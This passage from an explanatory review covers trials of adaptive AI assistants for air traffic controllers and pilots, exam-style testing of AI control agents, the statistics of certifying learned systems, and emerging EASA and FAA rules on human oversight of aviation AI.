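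A psychological model then predicted workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance. To set the model's values, the researchers studied four controllers from Italy and Germany during a week of simulations in November 2024. They tracked heart rate, eye movements and voice pitch, and also used EEG, skin sensors and questionnaires.

*Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) describes the final test, in which four controllers worked simulated traffic in Madrid from 17 to 21 March 2025. Traffic grew steadily in one scenario, declined in another and came in two bursts in the third. CODA picked out flights for an AI assistant to manage, and a yellow circle marked them on the screen. In the low-autonomy mode, the controller had to approve CODA's proposals. In the high-autonomy mode, the selected flights went to the AI automatically, and the controller could take them back.

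| What the researchers assessed | Result |
|---|---|
| Vigilance and situation awareness | Better |
| Stress and fatigue | Lower |
| Mental workload | No significant change |
| Conflicts at peak traffic | Fewer |
| Traffic handled | No measurable change |
| Forecasts of workload and fatigue | Reasonably close to expectations |
| Forecasts of stress and vigilance | Less accurate, and too static |

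Bonelli reports the direction of these effects but not their size, and four controllers are too few to establish any of them. Even if all four had improved on some measure, a test that counts how many people improved would give p = 0.125. The weak vigilance forecasts are a particular problem because a forecast that barely changes cannot warn of a lapse.

The project's accounts of workload also conflict. In July 2025, a CODA summary listed workload among the improvements. That October, Torsi, Bonelli and colleagues reported in *Cognitive Resilience and Human-AI Teaming in Air Traffic Control* that preliminary tests showed a statistically significant fall in perceived workload in dense traffic. Bonelli's finding of no significant change is more credible because it comes from the final simulation and is less flattering to the project.

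### Why the AI's flights still take attention

Bonelli attributes the unchanged workload partly to controllers still learning the system and partly to the need for them to monitor the AI's flights. Monitoring could easily take as much work as delegation saves, because the flights that are safest to delegate also need the least work.

In an invented example, a flight crosses a sector in 12 minutes without coming near other traffic. The controller spends 20 seconds on two radio exchanges and 24 seconds watching the flight (two seconds a minute). Delegating the flight to the AI saves the 20 seconds of talking, but the controller must still watch it to keep other aircraft away from it. If approving the transfer takes 5 seconds and checking the AI's instructions takes 12 seconds (one second a minute), the controller saves only 3 seconds.

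Controllers could reduce their workload by ignoring the flights the AI handles, but they would then be poorly prepared to take them back. Unchanged workload may therefore be acceptable if controllers' awareness improves, but it would not help a control centre that bought the assistant to handle more traffic with the same staff.

### Rules for delegating

In 2026, Veyrié and Kebir published CODA's detailed rules for delegation. In Manual mode, the assistant only monitors and informs the controller. In Proactive-Light mode, it recommends taking over a task and waits for approval. In Proactive-Strong mode, it starts taking over the task unless the controller vetoes it.

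The rules rate traffic, task load and the controller's need for support from 1 (low) to 3 (high), both now (X_c) and in the near future (X_p). For each, they calculate a weighted average:

S = w_c·X_c + w_p·X_p

With equal weights, traffic that is medium now and will soon be high scores 2.5. The highest of the three scores determines the mode. To prevent constant switching, the score must stay above a threshold for a set time before help increases, and below a lower threshold for at least as long before help decreases.

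The assistant may handle routine work, such as a change of transponder code, but must leave separation between aircraft to the controller. It must not take over tasks for a flight in a suspected conflict. These limits are much stricter than those in Torsi and colleagues' description of CODA, which includes separation among the duties the system could take over.

If the estimate of the controller's mental state is missing or doubtful, the assistant is not allowed to use Proactive-Strong mode. This is a sensible precaution, but the controller could lose help when time is shortest. Controllers talk and move most when they are busy, which is when the signals behind the estimate are most likely to fail. The assistant would then go back to asking for approval, or stop offering to take tasks.

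The formula also lets a high mental-state score alone increase automation, although the paper says elsewhere that traffic or task load should also be high. A faulty reading could therefore move tasks to the machine in light traffic. Requiring two high scores would fix this.

Controllers in the project's workshops objected to the original five-second veto period, and one suggested that 10 seconds would be better and 15 better still. They also wanted about five minutes' notice of mode changes, because these affect how they plan traffic. Only two controllers attended the final workshop, so these figures are starting points for testing.

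### A language model guided by brain measurements

*AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tried a similar idea with pilots. The system shines near-infrared light into the front of the head to measure changes in blood oxygen, which reflect brain activity. A classifier labels the pilot's working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, optimal or overloaded. PHI-3, a small language model from Microsoft, then selects the form of guidance (text, voice or a virtual hand pointing at the next control) and how much detail to give.

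Eight pilots worked through nine preflight procedures for a Black Hawk helicopter in virtual reality with a checklist alone, with guidance in a randomly chosen form, and with adaptive guidance.

| Measure | Adaptive guidance compared with checklist alone | Adaptive guidance compared with random guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory in the optimal state | More often | More often |
| Attention in the optimal state | No significant difference | No significant difference |
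| Perception in the optimal state | More often | Less often |
| Errors | More | No significant difference |
| Time to finish | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Pilots made about 36% fewer errors with the checklist alone than with the adaptive guidance. Wen and colleagues suggest that the guidance may have made the pilots complacent. They also write in the abstract and conclusion that the system led to faster completion, but the paper's results do not support this.

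The apparent benefit for working memory is also uncertain. Some brain data from two of the eight pilots were unusable. The classifier produced ten readings a second, and the very small margins of error suggest that the analysis treated successive readings as largely independent. The language model also confused attention with perception. A newer model would probably follow the rules better, but it could not correct a wrong reading from the sensors.

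This trial is more informative than Aricò and colleagues' experiment because its random guidance separates the effect of having guidance from the effect of adapting it. Adapting the guidance did not reduce errors. Pilots can apparently spend more time in a supposedly optimal mental state and still work less accurately.

### Brain signals and over-reliance

Brain measurements might also show when operators are relying on a machine too much. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, combined EEG with eye tracking to study vigilance in controllers using highly automated systems. Low vigilance is a reason to involve the controller more, rather than to take work away as with overload. An assistant that measured only workload could not distinguish a controller who was comfortably in control from one who had stopped paying attention.

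CODA's researchers combined brain and body measurements, questionnaires on trust and awareness, and traffic records into one index of how well controllers and AI worked together. Bonelli calls the index a strong indicator of collaboration, but low workload can raise such an index whether the AI is useful or the controller has stopped checking its work. Researchers could tell these cases apart by planting errors in the AI's work and seeing whether the brain measurements predict who misses them. Neither Bonelli nor Wen and colleagues describe such a test.

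### Objections and replies

People's signals differ, so a threshold that suits one controller may fail for another. Developers say they address this by calibrating the system for each person. That worked in a short experiment, but a person's signals may also change with sleep, illness or the fit of the headset, so controllers might have to recalibrate the system before every shift. According to CODA's own newsletter, discomfort and unreliable data remain problems even with newer sensors.

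Privacy concerns are harder to resolve with better engineering. In EASA's survey, more respondents doubted than trusted that a pilot's physiological data would stay private. The students in Aricò and colleagues' experiment could refuse to take part, but an employee may find it hard to refuse equipment that the job requires. Veyrié and Kebir describe CODA's mental-state score as a measure of the need for support, not of fitness for duty, but an employer with access to it could still use it to judge who copes well under pressure.

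The EU's AI Act bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Its preamble says that detecting pilots' fatigue to prevent accidents falls outside the ban. Measuring an operator's mental state for safety could therefore be lawful, but that would not settle who may see the results.

CODA's rules need only low, medium or high scores from the sensors, with an estimate of how reliable the scores are, so developers could pass just these to the assistant and delete the raw signals after each shift. But Veyrié and Kebir also want a log of what triggered each change, so that safety analysts can review it, and controllers in the workshops suggested alerting a supervisor to fatigue or overload. Both ideas could improve safety, but they would also let people other than the controller see the information. Staff and employers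 would need to agree in advance on who could see the information, for how long, and whether managers could use it in decisions about discipline or promotion.

Pilots interviewed by Zhang and Reicherts worried more that an AI would become a burden when they were already busy than about whether they could see how it worked. Supporters of adaptive automation can answer that an overloaded person may have no time to ask for help, and that operators remain in charge when they can approve or veto the machine's actions. This argument is stronger for aids that highlight an aircraft than for those that take over a task, because ignoring a highlight takes almost no effort.

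### What a larger trial would have to show

Anyone arguing for the sensors has to show that they add something to simpler information. A trial could compare four arrangements: no assistant, one that is always on, one that responds to traffic and tasks, and one that also uses the controller's mental state. If the last two did equally well, control centres could avoid the headsets and most of the privacy problem. Testing about 34 controllers under each of two arrangements would give an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between them (half a standard deviation).

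The trial's main outcomes should be losses of separation, missed errors and the amount of traffic handled safely, with the brain-based score reported separately. The researchers should also measure false triggers, the time controllers spend checking flights the AI handles, and how often help arrives too late. Some sessions should include, without warning, a wrong action by the assistant or a sensor failure at peak traffic. The trial should then follow the same controllers for months to see whether the calibration lasts and whether they still check the AI's work once they are used to it.

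## How the AI itself is tested, and what regulators ask for

The more often the AI is wrong, the more errors a pilot or controller has to catch, so developers also need to test the AI on its own. Researchers often do this by counting conflicts in simulated traffic. Trainee controllers, however, have to satisfy instructors who watch how they work, and Project Bluebird has tested AI agents in much the same way.

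### An exam for AI agents

New area controllers at NATS take a five-month course called Area Basic, where they direct simulated traffic in an invented sector. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* describes how the Bluebird team rebuilt the course's exercises in a digital twin, a computer model of British airspace. Developers can run their agents on about 30 practice exercises, but the team holds back the exam exercises, as the college does with trainees.

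The exam has three half-hour runs. An instructor watches each run, marks each competency on a four-point scale and writes a report. A separate assessor then considers the reports together and grades each competency as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. To pass, an agent must be satisfactory in every competency.

The team graded safety, controlling technique, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, but not the course's other two competencies, communication and human factors. The agents sent instructions through software instead of by radio, and the simulator updated the flight strips for them. A pass would therefore show less about an agent's ability than about a trainee's, and a trainee who passed would still have several stages of training ahead.

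Because the grades depend on judgement, the team also measured how well instructors agreed. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some performed by trainees and some by agents. Kendall's W, which measures agreement on how the runs rank from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.64, far above chance. The instructors were as consistent about agents as about trainees. But the average correlation between two instructors was only 0.59, so a different instructor could well have marked a particular run differently.

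The team tested two prototypes. Hawk follows rules drawn from training materials and interviews with experts. Falcon plans each flight as a series of points and levels, then repeatedly varies the plans and keeps the better ones.

| Agent and date of exam | Graded satisfactory | Graded unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling technique, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
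| Hawk, August 2025 | Coordination, controlling technique, planning | Safety |

In January, Hawk failed to get three aircraft to their agreed exit levels, and one of these misses affected two other sectors. Its developers then changed its rules to give exit levels more priority and to identify conflicts earlier. In August every aircraft left at the right level.

The written reports evidently helped the developers, but they also make the improvement harder to interpret. The paper describes only three exam exercises, so the team probably retested Hawk on the same ones after its developers had read what went wrong the first time. New exercises would better show whether Hawk had improved in general.

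### Separation maintained and separation ensured

Neither agent let two aircraft get too close, yet both failed on safety. The assessor noted that Hawk gave one unsafe clearance and in six cases had not ensured separation. Instructors expect a controller's instructions to keep aircraft apart even if something goes wrong and nobody gives another instruction.

Suppose aircraft A is level at 33,000 feet. Aircraft B is at 29,000 feet, wants to climb to 37,000, and will cross A's path in four minutes. If B starts climbing at once at 2,000 feet per minute, it will be 4,000 feet above A when they cross. A controller who clears B all the way to 37,000 feet will probably maintain separation. But if B's pilots start a minute late and climb at 1,500 feet per minute, B will be only 500 feet above A.

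To ensure separation, the controller can clear B to 32,000 feet and approve the rest of the climb once the aircraft have passed. If the radio fails in the meantime, B will still be 1,000 feet below A.

A test that only counted losses of separation would have given both agents full marks. That result would have been very weak evidence, because 90 minutes without a loss is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as two an hour. The instructors could learn more from the same 90 minutes because they recognised risky methods that happened to work. But their exam is still too short to measure how often an agent would cause a dangerous event.

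The design of Agent Mallard, a newer Bluebird prototype, addresses this weakness. To test a manoeuvre against lost radio contact, it simulates 15 minutes without further instructions, according to Kent and colleagues. It also relies on fixed routes with parallel lanes 3.5 nautical miles either side of the centreline, so aircraft in the left and right lanes stay 7 nautical miles apart.

Mallard's full evaluation is still to come. Kent and colleagues ran their first tests in the same digital twin that Mallard uses to check its plans. If the twin predicts an aircraft's climb wrongly, Mallard could approve an unsafe clearance and the test might not reveal it. Testing Mallard in a separately built simulator would reduce this risk.

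### Why learned systems are hard to certify

Hawk, Falcon and Mallard all work by following rules or searching for a solution, so engineers can inspect their methods. Neural networks, which learn from examples or from trial and error, are harder to inspect.

For conventional aircraft software, engineers specify what the system must do, divide this into detailed requirements, and check that the code meets each one. For a machine-learning system, they can write the overall requirement, such as recognising a runway in a camera image, but not a complete set of rules for what a runway looks like. Training examples take the place of those rules. EASA told a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026 that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

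Errors in the training data can become errors in the system. A conflict detector trained on one sector might perform poorly after the routes change, even though its code is the same. Rare events are a particular problem because there are few examples for training or testing.

EASA also wants developers to show that their testing covers all the conditions under which the system will operate. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one suggested method, which divides the range of conditions into small boxes and checks the data and the model's stability in each.

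This works when there are few conditions. If six quantities describe an encounter between two aircraft and each is divided into ten intervals, there are a million boxes. But a sector with ten aircraft, each described by five quantities, would have 10⁵⁰ boxes, far too many for any computer to check. Developers of a controller's assistant would instead have to justify treating many situations as equivalent, and that justification could be wrong.

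### How many hours without a failure?

Another approach is to run the system for a long time and count its failures. Let λ be the failure rate per hour. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, the probability of seeing none in T hours is:

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

To be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than λ, testers need to run the system without a failure for long enough that a system with failure rate λ would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. That takes T = −ln(0.05)/λ hours, or about 3/λ.

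| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one system running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

The last row is the usual standard for catastrophic equipment failures. The radar study of TCAS covered about nine million flight hours in a year, and at that pace, collecting three billion would take more than 300 years. A single failure during the test would raise the required hours from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ. If the developers then retrained the system, they could not simply carry over the earlier hours, because the new version might fail in different ways.

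A provider could collect hours faster by running an assistant in many sectors without showing its output to controllers. Running it around the clock in 100 sectors would produce 300,000 hours in about four months. This would be a good test of an assistant that only predicts conflicts, but a weaker test of one that issues clearances, because controllers would still be directing the aircraft and nobody would see the results of the assistant's own instructions.

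### What simulation and formal checking can add

In a simulator, aircraft can follow the assistant's instructions. According to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), Bluebird's model runs individual sectors about 50 times faster than real time. A hundred computers running at that speed could simulate 300,000 hours in two and a half days. Three billion hours would still take 1,000 computers almost seven years.

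Developers can save time by simulating mainly the dangerous situations. Suppose, using invented figures, that a certain radio failure happens once in 10,000 hours. If the agent handled 3,000 varied examples without an error, the developers could be 95% confident that it mishandles no more than one such failure in 1,000, which means at most one error of this kind in 10 million hours. The calculation doesn't cover dangers that nobody thought to simulate.

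It also depends on a realistic simulator. The Bluebird team checked its model by replaying trainees' instructions and comparing the aircraft's paths with those in the college's simulator. Average horizontal errors were about a quarter of a nautical mile or less. In one exam exercise, however, about 8% of aircraft strayed beyond the team's limits of 2.5 nautical miles or 500 feet, and staff had to check that this had not created or removed a conflict. Checking by hand is adequate for an exam, but a team could not do it for millions of simulated hours.

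Formal checking proves mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in a given range, rather than testing a sample of inputs. Researchers used a program called Reluplex to prove ten properties of neural networks built for an early version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that computing time grows exponentially with network size. They also cite a comparison of checking methods that found none that was both complete and able to handle large problems.

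Christensen and colleagues studied a case where a complete check is possible. The designers of ACAS X, the family of systems meant to replace TCAS, calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table. The full table needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory, but recent versions of one flight management computer have 512 megabytes. A neural network can compress the table but gets some entries wrong.

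The researchers compared networks with every entry in two simplified tables. Where a network was wrong, they stored the correct answer in a small backup table. The software checks the backup first and uses the network only if the backup has no answer. In the best designs, the network reproduced at least 97% of the entries and the backup corrected the rest. For horizontal manoeuvres, the combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table.

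This is an impressive result for a narrow problem. The simplified horizontal system assumes that both aircraft always fly at about 118 knots, and the researchers note that the full tables could be up to 10,000 times larger. They checked the points in the table but not every position between them. The compressed version will also reproduce any bad advice in the table.

Nobody has such a table for a controller's assistant, and controllers often solve the same conflict in different ways. Developers can still specify what the assistant must never do, such as send a clearance that would bring two aircraft within 5 miles of each other under listed conditions. A conventional program could check every clearance against that rule before it was sent. This could block many dangerous errors without requiring any proof about the network, though it would not make the advice good. The check would fail if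 the program and the network relied on the same faulty data.

### Rules that are still being written

In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, the first of two planned proposals for AI rules. It contains detailed specifications for "AI trustworthiness", which EASA presents as its response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that EASA also hoped to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

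According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, EASA's proposal covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems that learn from data. It leaves reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and generative AI for later, so a cockpit assistant built on a language model would not yet have a clear route to approval.

EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the second proposal, planned for 2026, would link this general framework to existing aviation rules. The affected rules include those on licensing pilots and controllers, according to EASA's description of the task.

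In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The new issue adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules or knowledge. The 2024 issue covers only machine learning, so it would not have covered a rules-based agent like Hawk.

| Document | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 02 (March 2024) | Guidance that EASA can apply to individual projects |
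| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Proposed specifications |
| EASA's second proposal | Planned for 2026 |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Draft guidance; comments closed in August |
| Joint EUROCAE and SAE standard for certifying AI | Draft in October; publication planned for 31 December |
| FAA's AI roadmap (2024) | Principles and plans, not requirements |

The standard in the table comes from two industry bodies, and developers could use it to show how they comply with the rules. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) gives the standard's draft status and target date.

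The UK Government's *EM on proposal to amend EU regulations on AI rules (COM(2025)836)* describes an EU plan to amend the AI Act and the main regulation on aviation safety. The amendment took effect in July 2026 and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### What developers would have to do

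The 2024 concept paper, on which EASA based its rulemaking, gives the most detailed picture of what developers may have to show. EASA makes these requests about the operator's role:

| Subject | What the developer or the organisation using the AI should provide |
|---|---|
| Explanation | Clear and valid reasons, at the right time, that let the operator judge whether a decision is appropriate |
| Override | Enough time and information to check or veto what a Level 2 system decides, and a system that can respond to a rejection |
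| Training | Instruction on the AI's limits and on what to do when it reports low confidence or unfamiliar conditions; licences that take AI into account |
| Monitoring after approval | Records of inputs, outputs and the operator's interactions; performance thresholds; checks for changes in the data the system receives |

The standard for explanations is good because it concerns whether operators can judge the advice, not whether they like it. But EASA also suggests that an operator who trusts the system may need less detail. The experiments on automation bias suggest the opposite, since someone who trusts a system too much most needs information that could reveal an error. Shortening explanations as trust grows could therefore make complacency worse.

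EASA also asks developers to ensure that a system "bears no risk of creating over-reliance". No useful assistant could meet that requirement literally, because people relied too much on an aid even when they knew it could fail. A limit on the share of planted errors that operators miss would be easier to test. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows that EASA planned to move over-reliance from its ethics objectives to its human-factors objectives, where such a test would fit better.

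European rules on equipment design protect controllers less than pilots. Certification rules for large aircraft already require designers to help crews avoid and manage errors with cockpit equipment. EASA acknowledges that the corresponding regulation for air traffic management has no human-factors requirements for equipment design. Safety assessments must consider the people affected by a change, but this is less specific than a rule about how a display or an alert should work.

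Aviation authorities assign software an assurance level based on how much harm its failure could do. EASA said it would at first accept no machine learning at the two most critical levels for aircraft systems, A and B, or at the most critical levels for ground systems. Christensen and colleagues cite projects that fitted machine learning into conventional certification up to level C, for tasks such as recognising runway signs. An AI that kept aircraft apart by itself would probably have to meet the stricter levels.

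The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) also recommends starting with lower-risk uses. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. Learned AI is easier to assure because operators use the same version that engineers tested. The roadmap also advises against treating AI as a person, which leaves responsibility with the people who design and use it. EASA is more willing to speak of human-AI teaming, but its concept paper also avoids treating AI as a person by referring to a system's "situation representation" instead of its "situation awareness".

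*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), by Barry Kirwan of EUROCONTROL, sets out 165 requirements for designers in eight areas, from human-centred design to an organisation's readiness to use the AI. Kirwan reports applying them to two prototypes, one for the cockpit and one for the control tower. The requirements have no legal force, but they could help designers find problems before a trial. Meeting most of them would not show how often operators catch the system's errors, and a single unmet requirement might matter more than many others.

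### Can "a human stays in charge" count as a safeguard?

A person's ability to overrule an AI is a reason to accept lower reliability only if that person would notice the AI's errors in time. EASA warned in its September 2026 paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI issues a dangerous clearance once in 1,000 hours, and a regulator allows at most one uncorrected dangerous clearance in 10 million hours. The controller could then miss no more than one in 10,000 of these clearances. By the same calculation as before, showing this with 95% confidence would require the controller to catch every one of about 30,000 planted errors.

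In the experiments described earlier, people fell far short of that standard. Skitka's students missed 41% of the events their aid failed to announce. At that rate, human oversight would reduce uncorrected errors by a factor of less than two and a half. Professionals might do much better, but six of the eight airline pilots who received only recommendations accepted Hanover without considering the traffic. People can also overrule a machine that is right, as the Tupolev crew did at Überlingen, so a fair test must also count harmful overrides.

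A regulator could still give human oversight some credit if the developer measured how often controllers catch the AI's errors. If controllers caught all 300 planted errors in a test, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that they miss no more than 1%. In the example, that would bring uncorrected errors down to one in 100,000 hours. The AI or a separate automatic check would have to provide the remaining hundredfold improvement. The planted errors would need to be realistic, rare and unannounced, or the controllers would be more alert than usual.

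It makes sense to keep a person in charge even when the measurable credit is small, because planted errors cover only failures that somebody has imagined. The crew of Qantas 32, for example, coped with damage that their aircraft's monitoring system had not taken into account. Regulators can require both an operator who can intervene and an AI that is safe enough for the times when that operator misses something.

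In its September paper, EASA proposes that scrutiny of a system should depend on how much people rely on it. EASA says that AI tools used by aviation organisations may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. This exemption is sensible when an engineer checks a calculation with no deadline, but it would be dangerous for a live assistant if the developer merely assumed that a busy controller verified everything.

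A good test result before approval may not last, because operators may check the AI's advice less after months of correct advice. EASA asks for records of how operators interact with the AI, and these would show some of this decline, such as operators accepting advice faster and more often. But operators might also accept advice faster because it had improved. Air traffic providers and airlines could tell the difference by continuing to plant errors in regular simulator training and reporting the share that operators catch.
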